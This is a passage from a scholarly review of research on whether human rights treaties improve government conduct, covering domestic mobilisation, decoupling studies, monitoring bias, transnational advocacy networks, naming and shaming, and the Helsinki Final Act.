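The Israeli case does not contradict him. Most governments that torture people deny it, but the Israeli government defended its interrogation methods as official policy, so the judges could rule on whether the methods were lawful without first establishing what had happened in the interrogation room.

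### What legislatures and protesters do

In Simmons's agenda channel, an executive that wants reform uses the treaty to push the legislature to act. Lupu's *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (2015) studied what happens when the executive is the one likely to break the treaty. It found that treaties improved rights more in countries with more legislative veto players, meaning parties or chambers whose consent the government needs to change policy. For example, a president whose party controls the whole legislature can pass a harsh emergency law quickly, while one who depends on a coalition partner has to persuade a party that may object to breaking the treaty.

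Evidence also suggests that treaties affect what legislators write. Thania Sanchez found that ratifying the Convention Against Torture led many, but not all, Latin American countries to change their criminal codes. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and Simmons compared national constitutions with the civil and political rights covenant and found that ratifiers' new constitutions resembled it much more closely than their old ones had. Simmons reports that the treaty and the constitution were each associated with better practice, and that some of the treaty's effect came through the constitution. David Law and Mila Versteeg suggest instead that the covenant probably copied or reinforced trends that constitutions were already following.

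Protest is the hardest channel to assess because governments may respond to it with more repression. In Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter's model (*Treaties, Tenure, and Torture*, 2013), a treaty encourages people to challenge the government, which gives a leader more reason to repress them, but it also makes a court case more likely, which discourages repression. Leaders who fear losing office worry most about the protesters, while secure leaders can tolerate protest and worry more about the courts. Using data on the Convention Against Torture, Conrad and Ritter found that ratification reduced repression under secure leaders but had no effect under insecure ones.

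This result complicates Simmons's prediction about countries in transition, where leaders are often insecure. Both results can hold, since a country can have unsettled institutions and a secure leader. But more mobilisation does not necessarily lead to more respect for rights, and Simmons's calculation of the value and likelihood of success leaves out how the government will react.

### Would a domestic law do as well?

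In 2011 New York University held a symposium on Simmons's book, and its law journal published the papers the following year. Howse and Teitel (2012), in *Beth Simmons's Mobilizing for Human Rights*, welcomed the book as a leading example of research that looks beyond compliance to a treaty's many effects inside a state. But Swaine (2012), in *Ersatz Treaties*, asked why these effects required a treaty. A constitution or statute can also change the agenda, support a lawsuit and give campaigners something to cite. Judges and lawyers usually know domestic law better, and a constitution is harder for the next government to change.

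Swaine takes two examples from Simmons's own cases. In Colombia, the number of internationally active women's organisations grew with ratification of the women's convention, but it was more strongly linked to a new constitution that mirrored parts of the convention. Most states do not recognise Taiwan, so it cannot formally join the covenant on civil and political rights, but it has worked to apply the covenant at home without the international obligation. Swaine suspects that the real advantage of a treaty is the activity it prompts abroad, such as the work of international committees, which Simmons plays down.

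Simmons replies that treaties and constitutions are not rivals. Treaties often take effect through constitutions, and having the same right in both gives people more than one forum in which to defend it. That is a good answer if a country can have both, but a weaker one if campaigners have the money and energy for only one, which is the situation that worries Swaine. Humanity's *Simmons, social mobilization, and the civil rights movement* makes the related point that even if treaties make a difference compared with doing nothing, they may make less difference than some other strategy.

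Teitel argued that Simmons's book neglected regional institutions. Courts in Chile and Peru, for example, changed their rulings after decisions by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Simmons accepted the criticism but thought regional influence would matter most where local groups used it.

Joel Trachtman and Eric Posner have suggested that governments ratify in return for benefits from other states. If so, aid or trade might explain some of the improvements that Simmons attributes to treaties. She and Richard Nielsen found virtually no evidence that ratification brought more aid, trade or investment. Ratifiers did not get much praise either. In 3,625 daily briefings between 1991 and 2008, the US State Department completely ignored ratifications of human rights agreements.

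Posner also argued that governments may comply less with provisions that are hard to measure, which would make treaties look more effective in Simmons's tests than they are. She answered that this called for more research, not more hypothetical examples. In the debate reported in *From Rights to Reality* (NYU Journal of International Law and Politics, 2011), he offered China as a harder case. Its government had lifted 200 million people out of poverty in three decades while violating human rights treaties, and he thought nobody could know whether it would have done as well if it had complied. Simmons said that treaties were no substitute for peace, democracy or development, a more modest claim than the one Posner was attacking.

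Hollyer and Rosendorff accepted her findings on young democracies, but they found that autocrats who ratified treaties such as the Convention Against Torture had generally tortured more beforehand than those who did not. Ratification changed their behaviour little, if at all, and they stayed in power longer than non-ratifiers. Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that breaking a treaty exposes an autocrat to punishment, so one who ratifies and goes on torturing shows opponents how much he will risk to keep power.

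Simmons objects to the signalling theory because almost all governments deny torturing anyone, which makes little sense if they want their opponents to notice the torture. She also puts the difference in torture between autocracies that did and did not ratify at only about 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale. Her objection is persuasive, but it does not explain why the ratifiers stayed in power longer. Perhaps autocrats who already felt safe saw little risk in ratifying.

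## Empty promises: when governments ratify and do not change

An autocrat who ratifies a treaty against torture and goes on torturing is an extreme case of decoupling, a lasting gap between formal commitment and actual practice. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. Companies and public bodies often adopt rules because others expect respectable organisations to have them, then carry on much as before. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) applies this idea to treaties. One example is Guatemala, which ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982, while its government was reportedly imprisoning and murdering political opponents. By 1992 it had ratified all six of the main United Nations human rights treaties, yet violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

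The best-known statistical studies of the 2000s found, roughly, that governments that ratified treaties treated their citizens no better than they would have otherwise. If so, domestic groups get little out of the treaties. Researchers have argued since then about whether the treaties are ineffective or the data are flawed.

### Why a repressive government would ratify

A government risks little by ratifying a human rights treaty, even if it does not comply. The committees that monitor these treaties can question a government and publish criticism, but they cannot fine it or withhold anything it wants. Many of the treaties also took effect during the Cold War, when a repressive government could expect its superpower ally to defend or ignore what it did at home.

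Hathaway argues that governments benefit from ratification because of the impression it makes on others. She compares it to a vote in the US Congress that pleases an audience whether or not it has any effect. The audience for a human rights treaty is mostly abroad, and some of it cares little whether the government keeps its commitments. For example, a company that wants to invest in a repressive country may have to reassure shareholders who care about human rights, and it can point to a ratified treaty.

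Governments that do not intend to comply gain credit for ratifying only because other governments are sincere and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart. Pressure to join also grows with membership, because a government that stays out looks deviant once most states have ratified. Later members are therefore likely to include more governments that are unwilling or unable to comply.

Ratification might make repression worse. If foreign critics criticize a government less once it has ratified, it has less reason to reform, and the treaty becomes a substitute for change. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this "radical decoupling". However, Simmons and Nielsen's work suggests that governments seldom receive such a reward for ratifying. A government could still ratify in the mistaken hope of a reward, but a reward it never received is less likely to have shielded it from criticism.

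Some decoupling involves no cynicism. A foreign ministry may ratify a treaty in good faith while police officers go on beating suspects, because they have always done so and nobody has trained them to investigate crimes any other way. One branch of a divided government may join a treaty that another refuses to carry out. Money and training might help in these cases, as the managerial view suggests, but they will do little when a president wants the beatings to continue.

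### What Hathaway measured

Hathaway assembled data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. For torture, a researcher under her guidance read the State Department's annual human rights reports from 1985 onwards and scored each country from 1 to 5, based largely on the words the reports used. "Common" torture scored 4 and "widespread" torture scored 5. A second researcher rescored a fifth of the data, and the two agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The fair trial measure combined ten elements, such as the right to a lawyer and the right to appeal, into a score from 1 to 4.

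She first compared the averages of countries that had ratified with those of countries that had not. Then she estimated how practice changed with each year since ratification, allowing for war, wealth, democracy, population, the previous year's score and fixed differences between countries. Lower numbers are better on all her measures, so a positive estimate in the last column means practice was worse than expected.

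| Treaty and practice | Average, ratifiers | Average, others | Estimate per year since ratification (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention: genocide, 0–5 | 0.074 | 0.093 | 0.047 (0.021) |
| Convention Against Torture: torture, 1–5 | 2.70 | 2.76 | 0.033 (0.020) |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: fair trials, 1–4 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 0.030 (0.047) |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: civil liberties, 1–7 | 3.77 | 4.66 | −0.006 (0.008) |
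| Convention on the Political Rights of Women: men's share of parliament | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.0004 (0.0003) |

Ratifiers have the better average in every row, but the advantage disappears once she allows for the other influences. The standard error measures uncertainty, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Only the genocide estimate passes this test, and it points the wrong way. (Except in the last row, the estimates show the direction of a relationship and not its size in points on the scale.)

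The unfavourable results are sensitive to how the model is specified. Hathaway included country fixed effects, which essentially compare each country with itself over time. When she removed them, the genocide result was no longer significant and the torture result became significant. Her most striking estimate, 0.313 with a standard error of 0.096, is for a regional treaty against torture in the Americas.

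Full democracies that ratified did somewhat better. They had less genocide and more women in parliament than expected, but also more torture. Most of the favorable results disappeared when the group also included less complete democracies.

Hathaway claimed that no treaty was reliably associated with better human rights practices and that several were associated with worse ones. She did not conclude that treaties cause abuse, but she thought it premature to rule out harm.

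### Treaties and links to civil society

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They measured murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment on a single five-point scale, again based mainly on the State Department's reports. Their scale runs in the opposite direction from Hathaway's, with 5 for the least repressive states, so a negative estimate means more repression.

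Their article claims that ratification alone does not improve a government's behaviour and can be associated with worse behaviour. The estimate for each additional treaty ratified, out of the six, was −0.069 (standard error 0.02). The article also claims that links to international civil society, measured by the number of international non-governmental organisations (INGOs) to which a country's citizens belonged, are associated with better behaviour. The estimate for each INGO was 0.0003 (standard error 0.0001), and the average country had links to 495 of them. On these figures, about 230 memberships would offset one ratification.

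An otherwise average autocracy with typical links abroad had an estimated 28 per cent chance of being in the "widespread repression" category if it had ratified none of the treaties and a 42 per cent chance if it had ratified all six. For an autocracy that had ratified all six, the estimated chance fell from 46 per cent with no links to 37 per cent with strong ones.

The second claim has stronger support. Treaties and repression scores both changed a good deal over the period, so it matters whether the model accounts for conditions in each year. With year effects added, the treaty estimate shrank to −0.034 with a standard error of 0.024, which could be due to chance. The estimate for civil society links rose slightly, to 0.0005, and remained significant.

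If the second claim is right, it supports the idea that people inside a country can enforce its commitments. Citizens with contacts abroad are more likely to know their rights and to get news of abuses out. Their government will also find it harder to dismiss complaints as foreign interference when it has publicly endorsed the same principles. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that civil society thus supplies the enforcement that the treaties lack. They call the result a "paradox of empty promises" because governments that ratified for show helped make human rights a standard that campaigners could use against them. Daniel Thomas had already made a similar argument about the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and the Soviet bloc.

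But an individual ratification plays very little part in this argument. Campaigners can appeal to a worldwide norm whether or not their own government has joined a treaty, and on this argument links abroad should help in both cases. The findings therefore support the part of the domestic explanation that concerns organised citizens and weaken the part that concerns a country's own legal promise.

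The measure of civil society is also crude, because it counts INGOs in general, not just those concerned with human rights. The causation may run the other way, since a government that is becoming less repressive will probably let more of its citizens join foreign organisations.

### The most repressive governments

Simmons's results suggested that treaties help most in countries between stable autocracy and stable democracy. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2007) examined the countries that need help most. It used Amnesty International's reports for 1976 to 2003 to study the civil and political rights covenant and the Convention Against Torture, focusing on states that were already repressive when they ratified. These states had joined as readily as states that respected rights.

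Defenders of the treaties could reply that earlier studies had not waited long enough. It takes time for officials to learn new habits and for a country to train judges and police. Progress may also come in bursts, which a measure that assumes steady change would miss. The paper therefore estimated the effect separately for each of the first fifteen years after ratification, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero.

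In the same study, the very worst governments, those that terrorised their whole populations, had about a 50 per cent chance of improving by at least one step on the scale, whether they had ratified either treaty or neither. Many of them did improve, so a campaigner who looked only at ratifiers could easily have credited the treaty.

These estimates are too imprecise to prove that the treaties had no effect. One year after ratification of the Convention Against Torture, the estimate for repressive states was −0.019, with a standard error of 0.238, on a scale where higher scores mean more repression. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 38 per cent in the odds of a worse score to a rise of about 56 per cent. This test could not have detected a one-fifth cut in those odds, which would be well worth having.

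The 2007 article also tested whether the treaties worked better in combination with civil society. Across all states, the covenant on civil and political rights did. The estimates imply that ratifying it was associated with more repression in countries with few non-governmental organisations and less in countries with more than about 450. Where a government had ratified neither treaty, having more organisations was not associated with less repression. This fits the domestic explanation better than the 2005 result does, because the groups and the legal promise seem to reduce repression only in combination. But the two articles use different models, so the later one does not directly refute the earlier one.

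Among states that were repressive when they ratified, the interaction between ratification and civil society was weaker, and neither it nor the interaction with democracy was statistically significant by the usual test. The paper concludes that neither civil society nor democracy makes the treaties effective where governments are most abusive. This is plausible, since leaders who keep power through terror have much to lose from reform and can arrest the people who demand it.

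### Why ratifiers may look worse than they are

Governments choose whether and when to ratify, and the reasons for their choice may also affect repression. Suppose a new government takes power during an insurgency and ratifies several treaties to win recognition abroad. The insurgency then grows, and the army starts killing villagers. Researchers will find that repression rose after ratification, even if the treaties did not affect it.

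Researchers can reduce this selection effect in several ways:

- **Allowing for known influences.** All three studies take account of wealth, democracy and population, and most of their models also allow for war or the previous year's repression. This deals only with influences that somebody has measured. A government's private intentions are not among them.
- **Comparing a country with itself.** Hathaway's fixed country differences remove anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial history. They do not remove a change that happens around the time of ratification, like the insurgency.
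- **Using earlier values.** Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui repeated their 2005 analysis with the explanatory factors measured one or more years earlier, and the results barely changed. This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, in which this year's repression leads to this year's ratification, but a conflict that lasts a decade would still distort the result.
- **Finding an outside influence on ratification.** Simmons later used this method. Hathaway had wanted to, but could not find a suitable influence.

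The answer depends on which of these methods researchers use, since neither Lupu nor Simmons found the harm that Hathaway's figures suggested. The claim that treaties make governments more repressive therefore has much less support than the claim that they often make no detectable difference.

### Whether the monitors became stricter

The scores themselves may also be inaccurate. Hathaway's torture score for Israel was 4 in 1989, 1 from 1990 to 1992, and 4 again in 1997, although interrogators had official approval for physical pressure throughout. Anyone comparing the years just after Israel ratified the torture convention with the late 1990s would conclude that torture had become far worse. The State Department described the occupied territories separately, which may explain some of the low scores.

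Random mistakes of this kind would tend to make a treaty's effect harder to detect, but a steady change in how monitors work could make the effect appear reversed. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that Amnesty International and the State Department had become stricter over the decades, investigating more thoroughly, reaching more places and treating more kinds of conduct as abuse. Human rights scores had stayed roughly flat since the 1970s, but if the standard was rising, flat scores would mean that governments had improved.

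An invented example shows how this can change the sign of a treaty's effect. Country A ratifies a treaty against torture in 1990, and country B never does. Monitors discover one in three cases of torture in 1985 and three in four in 2000.

| | 1985 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, actual cases | 300 | 200 |
| Country A, reported cases | 100 | 150 |
| Country B, actual cases | 300 | 300 |
| Country B, reported cases | 100 | 225 |

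After country A ratifies the treaty, torture falls by a third, but reported torture rises by half, from 100 cases to 150, because a larger share of cases is discovered. The reports alone make the treaty look harmful. A researcher who knows that the discovery rate is one third before ratification and three quarters after can divide the reported cases by these rates. This gives 300 actual cases before and 200 after, so the treaty looks helpful.

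The example also shows a way round the problem. In 2000 the monitors are equally strict with both countries, so a comparison between them in that year favours the treaty without any correction. Year effects do much the same thing in a statistical model. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui added them in 2005, the harmful estimate roughly halved and lost its significance, as Fariss's argument would suggest. But it did not turn into a benefit. (That version of the model also left out the previous year's repression, so the comparison is not exact.)

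Year effects do not correct for monitors becoming stricter mainly with countries that have ratified. Hathaway thought the reverse more likely, because the State Department seemed to give countries the benefit of the doubt just after they joined. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui took a random sample of 15 countries and compared the State Department's sections on torture from three years before each ratified the torture convention with those from three years after. They saw no systematic increase in reporting.

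Their figures look less reassuring than that. Of the 14 countries in the sample that had ratified, 11 had a longer section afterwards, and the median length rose from 164 words to 407. Repression scores improved only in Benin and Kuwait, and both had shorter sections. They attribute the longer reports to worse repression, but longer reports could also produce worse scores. They did not look at countries that had never ratified over the same years, so the growth may be unrelated to the treaty. It does suggest that the State Department was describing torture in more detail by the 1990s, which is part of what Fariss claims.

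Fariss corrected the scores using data on genocide, mass killing and political executions, which researchers compile from many sources and revise when new evidence appears. His statistical model treats the standard for these records as constant and lets the standard behind the annual reports vary. If killings become rarer while the report scores stay flat, he can infer from the model that the monitors have become stricter. On the corrected scores, respect for human rights improved over time, and ratification of the Convention Against Torture was associated with better practices.

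David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that this result depended too heavily on the data on killings. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model still produced the same improving trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every kind of data could influence the result in a similar way, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his finding in a reply the following year.

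The test with random numbers is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the corrected scores to study torture. Mass killing and torture need not rise and fall together. A government that stops massacring villagers may start torturing suspects in police stations, partly because this attracts less attention. Under Fariss's model, the resulting bad torture reports would tend to count as a sign of stricter monitoring. His critics' alternative, however, gives little weight to the possibility that monitors did become stricter, which is hard to dismiss because the reports grew longer. The true trend probably lies between the two, so both the direction and the size of the torture convention's effect remain uncertain.

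### Treaties in other fields

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader synthesis in PNAS. They gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 they judged higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that showed any potential to make these other treaties more effective.

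The pattern resembles what Downs and colleagues would have predicted. It also fits the contrast between the steel tariff, which invites retaliation, and the torture treaty. But exporters and investors inside the country often profit from trade agreements, which may also explain the pattern. The synthesis cannot separate these two explanations because it classifies treaties by their subject and terms, not by the strength of their domestic supporters.

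The paper also concluded that where treaties did work, they worked through socialisation and norms more than through longer-term legal processes. This is awkward for accounts that rely on courts. A lawsuit like the one against Israel's interrogators, which took most of a decade, may be unusual.

If many studies of human rights treaties use scores from increasingly strict monitors, the average of their results will be biased in the same direction as each result. An average can also hide an effect that occurs in only some countries. Suppose a treaty improves practice by half a point on a five-point scale in 30 countries with active campaigners and fairly independent courts, and does nothing in 120 others. The average improvement is only a tenth of a point, which would be hard to detect in most of these studies, although many people in the 30 countries would be safer.

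## How local groups gain force through allies abroad

Campaigners in a repressive country may have no independent courts or free elections to use, but they may still get help from abroad. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern, because a demand that the government has blocked leaves the country and returns as foreign pressure.

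### The boomerang pattern

The pattern has four steps:

1. A government bans, arrests or ignores a local group that wants it to change its behaviour.
2. The group sends information to sympathisers abroad, such as human rights organisations, churches, exiles and journalists. Keck and Sikkink call these people and the local group together a transnational advocacy network.
3. The network persuades a foreign government or an international organisation to act, for example by holding up a loan.
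4. The government at home makes a concession to relieve the pressure, which may give the local group more room to work.

In this version the local group starts the campaign. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns started by international organisations, which look for local partners after failing to change an international policy alone. This makes it less clear whose interests the campaign represents.

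Keck and Sikkink distinguish four tactics. Information politics means collecting credible facts quickly and getting them to people who can use them. Symbolic politics means using an image or story to make a distant situation meaningful, as the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo did when they marched through Buenos Aires in white headscarves to demand news of their missing children. Leverage politics means getting a powerful ally to apply pressure the group cannot apply itself. Accountability politics means holding a government to a principle it has publicly endorsed.

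Accountability politics requires an earlier official promise, such as the Helsinki Final Act, which Soviet-bloc dissidents could cite after their governments signed it. Leverage politics can work without one, since a foreign legislature can cut aid to a government that tortures people even if that government never signed a treaty against torture. A campaign that succeeds through leverage alone is evidence that foreign pressure can work, but it provides little evidence about the value of international commitments.

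### Argentina and Nigeria

The Argentine armed forces seized power in March 1976. They abducted suspected opponents, tortured and killed thousands of them in secret, and denied holding them. Judges rejected most petitions from the victims' relatives, so the relatives and local human rights groups took their evidence abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission in November 1976 and published a report the next year. The United States cut military aid in 1977, and Congress then banned arms sales.

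In 1978 the US Export-Import Bank refused to finance turbines for an Argentine dam. Vice President Walter Mondale told the head of the junta that the loan could go ahead if Argentina invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to investigate. The junta agreed, and the commission visited in September 1979, took thousands of complaints and published a report that contradicted the junta's denials.

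The invitation is the easiest concession to credit to foreign pressure, because the United States offered something specific in return. Disappearances also fell steeply after 1977, but by then the armed forces had killed, jailed or driven out most of the people they were hunting, so abductions might have fallen anyway. The junta fell after losing the Falklands war to Britain in 1982. Local groups' records then helped the new elected government investigate the disappearances. Sikkink (2008), in *From Pariah State to Global Protagonist*, credits Argentina's 1984 truth commission report and 1985 trials of the juntas with helping to start a wider trend towards prosecuting former leaders.

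Argentina, the best-known example of the boomerang pattern, is mainly a case of leverage. It did not ratify the American Convention on Human Rights until 1984 or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights until 1986. The junta had inherited weaker commitments, such as the American Declaration of 1948, but most of the pressure on it came through aid, arms and loans.

Nigeria was in almost the opposite position. It joined the covenant in July 1993, and General Sani Abacha took power that November. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008) describes how his government jailed critics, shot protesters and, in 1995, hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners for the Ogoni people. Human rights organisations published dozens of reports and press releases, and United Nations bodies passed resolutions. Abacha responded with a book and video about Nigeria's image, local elections and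 supposedly spontaneous rallies, while his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting. The repression worsened, and he stayed in power until he died in 1998.

The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria after the hangings and several countries restricted arms sales, but the large buyers of its oil kept buying. Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, though they fit Keck and Sikkink's view that a network needs a target vulnerable to pressure. Outside pressure also requires a network, and few organisations abroad were ready to take up the case when Mexican troops shot student protesters in 1968. Mexico created a national human rights commission only in 1990, when foreign groups were publishing critical reports and its president wanted a trade agreement with the United States.

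### The spiral model

*The Power of Human Rights* (1999), edited by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink, turned the boomerang pattern into a longer sequence, which it examined in eleven countries. The editors called it the spiral model and divided it into five phases:

1. **Repression.** The government keeps its opponents too weak to challenge it, and little information gets out.
2. **Denial.** A network draws attention to the abuses, and the government rejects the criticism as foreign interference.
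3. **Tactical concessions.** The government releases some prisoners or admits inspectors to reduce the pressure, and local groups use the opening to organise.
4. **Prescriptive status.** The government accepts the norm as valid, ratifies treaties and changes its laws.
5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Officials respect the norm as a matter of routine.

Leaders often underestimate the third phase because they think a few concessions carry little risk. But once they start defending their record in terms of human rights, they find it harder to dismiss the next complaint. They can respond to the growing opposition with a crackdown, which may stop the process for years.

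Simmons's theory starts with ratification, but in the spiral model ratification comes in the fourth phase, after a long campaign. If the model is right, that campaign may explain some of the improvement that follows ratification. This would be another form of the selection effect.

*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013) revised the model and acknowledged that it had said too little about how a government moves from the fourth phase to the fifth, where decoupling occurs. It gave more weight to whether the regime is democratic, whether the state controls its territory and officials, and whether compliance depends on a few leaders or on thousands of police officers. It also considered how far a government depends on foreign money and how much it cares about its standing abroad. The United States' treatment of detainees after 2001 showed that an established democracy could move backwards.

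These conditions make the model more realistic but harder to test. If a country stops at the third phase, a researcher can usually find at least one unfavourable condition to explain why.

### Whose pressure it is

Voters, judges or protesters penalise the government in the domestic mechanism, while a foreign government or international organisation does so in the boomerang pattern. That outside actor has its own reasons for choosing whom to penalise and when to stop.

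Even the first stage, publicity, is selective. Hafner-Burton reports that in 2000 eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror, which covers killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Only three of them were among the ten Amnesty International criticised most, a list that also included Britain and the United States. Earlier research she cites found that Amnesty published more about powerful countries and those receiving Western military assistance. This may be a sensible use of a small budget, because pressure on an aid recipient is more likely to work, but it leaves victims in less prominent countries with little help.

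Allies abroad can also withdraw their support. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his administration sought friendlier relations with the Argentine junta. Disappearances still did not return to their earlier level, perhaps because local groups and the commission's report had made them riskier, or because the junta had few opponents left to abduct. If only foreign pressure restrains a government, the restraint ends when the pressure does. Restraint lasts longer if the concessions won through that pressure strengthen a court, a newspaper or a campaign group at home, which can then act as a domestic compliance constituency.

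### What follows naming and shaming

Hafner-Burton tested the effect of naming and shaming, or publicly criticising a government for breaking a norm or promise, in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted how many of three sources had criticised each country in a given year: Amnesty International, two Western news magazines (*The Economist* and *Newsweek*), and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. She then compared this count with the country's later scores for political terror (0 to 8) and for violations of political rights, such as rigged elections (0 to 6). Higher scores are worse on both scales. She controlled for much the same factors as the treaty studies did.

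In her basic model, criticism from more sources had no clear relationship with terror or political rights scores a year later. Five years later, each additional source was associated with a terror score 0.206 higher and a political rights score 0.071 lower, although the political rights result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Torture and disappearances, measured separately, increased slightly after a year. The results are stronger evidence that shaming does not reduce terror than that it increases terror.

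She gives two reasons why governments might improve political rights while continuing to use terror. The first is limited capacity, since a president can call an election or change a law more easily than he can control every prison guard. Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria's elected president after military rule, carried out political reforms but could not stop ethnic fighting. The second is strategy, since a ruler such as Abacha or Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe can hold an election to please foreign critics and have his opponents beaten to avoid losing. Her statistics cannot distinguish between these explanations.

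Hafner-Burton found that criticism was associated with almost no change in political rights in countries that had ratified a treaty, where accountability politics ought to work best. For each additional source of criticism, her estimates add up to a rise of 0.009 in these countries' political rights score a year later, compared with a fall of 0.075 in countries that had not ratified. Democracies did not respond better than other countries.

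Hafner-Burton acknowledges that terror might have risen further without the criticism. Campaigners also tend to criticise governments during crises, when terror may be rising anyway. Publicity, like stricter monitoring, may also expose more abuse. Sikkink (2018) argues in *The Information Paradox* that effective information campaigns can make advocacy look ineffective.

Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, reached a more favourable conclusion using data on criticism by more than 400 human rights organisations. They found that shaming improved human rights practices only when the organisations also had a presence inside the country, when other states, individuals or organisations added pressure, or both. Their result is closer to the boomerang pattern than Hafner-Burton's because they considered who was working on each side of the border.

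Local groups could help by telling foreigners what is happening, but information also reaches people at home. In *Makers and Shapers*, Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012) argue that worsening abuse does not by itself make people in repressive countries think less of their government's human rights record. People there also need information, which human rights organisations can provide. A single report can therefore start a foreign campaign and help a domestic constituency of the kind Dai describes.

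Later work casts doubt on the pattern's third step, in which a foreign power applies pressure. Murdie and Peksen (2014), in *The impact of human rights ingo shaming on humanitarian interventions*, found that shaming made military intervention more likely, so campaigners can get foreign governments to act. *The path of the boomerang* estimated that campaigning improved human rights overall, but that the sanctions and interventions it prompted undid some of the benefit. Murdie and Davis may have reached different findings on outside pressure because they counted many kinds, not just the most coercive.

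Sanctions may also help a campaign win even if they make life harder for people in the meantime. Liou, Murdie and Peksen (2023) found in *Pressures From Home and Abroad* that sanctions made nonviolent campaigns with far-reaching aims more likely to succeed, especially when the sanctions were costly or came from several countries. Costs to the ruler's supporters can encourage them to defect, but this works only if there is a movement at home to exploit the split.

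### When criticism causes a backlash

Snyder (2019) considers the evidence for shaming mixed and the theory behind it even weaker. He argues that people may take foreign criticism of their country as contempt for them as a group. Leaders who defend the criticised practice can use the resulting anger to recruit supporters, and the movement they build may outlast the shaming campaign. He cites as an example the Trump administration's separation of asylum-seeking parents from their children, which he says drew intense shaming with little result. That example is debatable, since Trump signed an order against the practice in June 2018 during the outcry, and much of the criticism came from Americans.

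The political scientist Rochelle Terman emphasises the critic's relationship with the target. A rival may gain from criticism even if it changes nothing, because it embarrasses an opponent and pleases voters at home. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing, according to Public Seminar. A friend has more to lose by criticising, and the target usually wants to protect the relationship.

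Terman and Erik Voeten found some support for this in the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. Governments criticized their strategic partners more gently, but were more likely to accept criticism from them. However, accepting a recommendation is only another promise, so the finding does not show that friendly criticism changes what the police do.

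Backlash is therefore most likely when the criticism comes from a rival, when people can see it as an attack on their nation or religion, or when a leader fears losing power. Local groups may reduce the first two risks by making the demand themselves, but a government can then accuse them of working for foreigners.

### Laws and cuts that weaken local groups

That accusation has become the basis for many laws. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign funding for non-governmental organisations between 1993 and 2012. In 2009 Ethiopia banned human rights work by groups that received more than a tenth of their income from abroad. Many local human rights groups closed or changed their work.

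Newer laws target several steps of the boomerang pattern. In April 2025, Peru adopted a law that penalises organisations for using foreign aid to support legal action against the state, including before international bodies. The same month, Georgia began to require government approval for foreign grants to local groups. El Salvador imposed a 30 per cent tax on foreign funding in May 2025, and Cristosal, one of its leading human rights organisations, moved its staff out of the country in July.

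Donors have also withdrawn support. In March 2025 the United States said it was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, which closed as a separate body that July. The cuts went far beyond human rights work, but they removed a major source of money for independent media and civic groups. In August the State Department published much shorter annual human rights reports that left out whole categories of abuse. This left campaigners with less official evidence to cite and made the reports a less consistent source for researchers, who base many of their human rights scores on them.

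If Murdie and Davis are right that shaming works better with organisations inside the country, losing those organisations will also make criticism from abroad less effective. How much less effective will depend on how governments use the new laws. Suparna Chaudhry and Andrew Heiss found in 2022 that actual repression of civil society predicted later abuses, but that laws against non-governmental organisations were poor predictors by themselves.

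## The Helsinki Final Act and the monitoring groups of the Soviet bloc

Campaigners in the Soviet bloc in the 1970s had no free elections or independent courts, and anyone who criticised the government in public risked years in a labour camp. The commitment they relied on, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, created no legal obligations, and the communist governments that signed it meant to ignore part of it. Some scholars nevertheless think it helped to end communist rule in Europe. If they are right, an international promise can help a country's citizens even when they have almost no power to enforce it.

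### What the 35 states signed

The Final Act resulted from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), about two years of talks among the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe, including the Soviet Union. Leaders of 35 states signed it on 1 August 1975. *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* (Badalassi and Snyder) explains that negotiators sorted the subjects into "baskets". The first basket contained ten principles for relations between states, reproduced in full in CVCE's *Helsinki Decalogue* (1975). The second covered trade and science, and the third covered human contacts, such as reuniting divided families and letting people marry or travel across the East–West border.

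The Soviet Union mainly wanted Principle III, which declared Europe's frontiers inviolable, because no general peace treaty had confirmed the borders left by the Second World War. According to a study in the online library Atlas of Torture, the Soviet Union obtained recognition of the division of Europe and of its own dominance in the east. Western European governments wanted Principle VII, on respect for human rights, and the third basket. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told President Ford in 1974 that the agreement was "meaningless".

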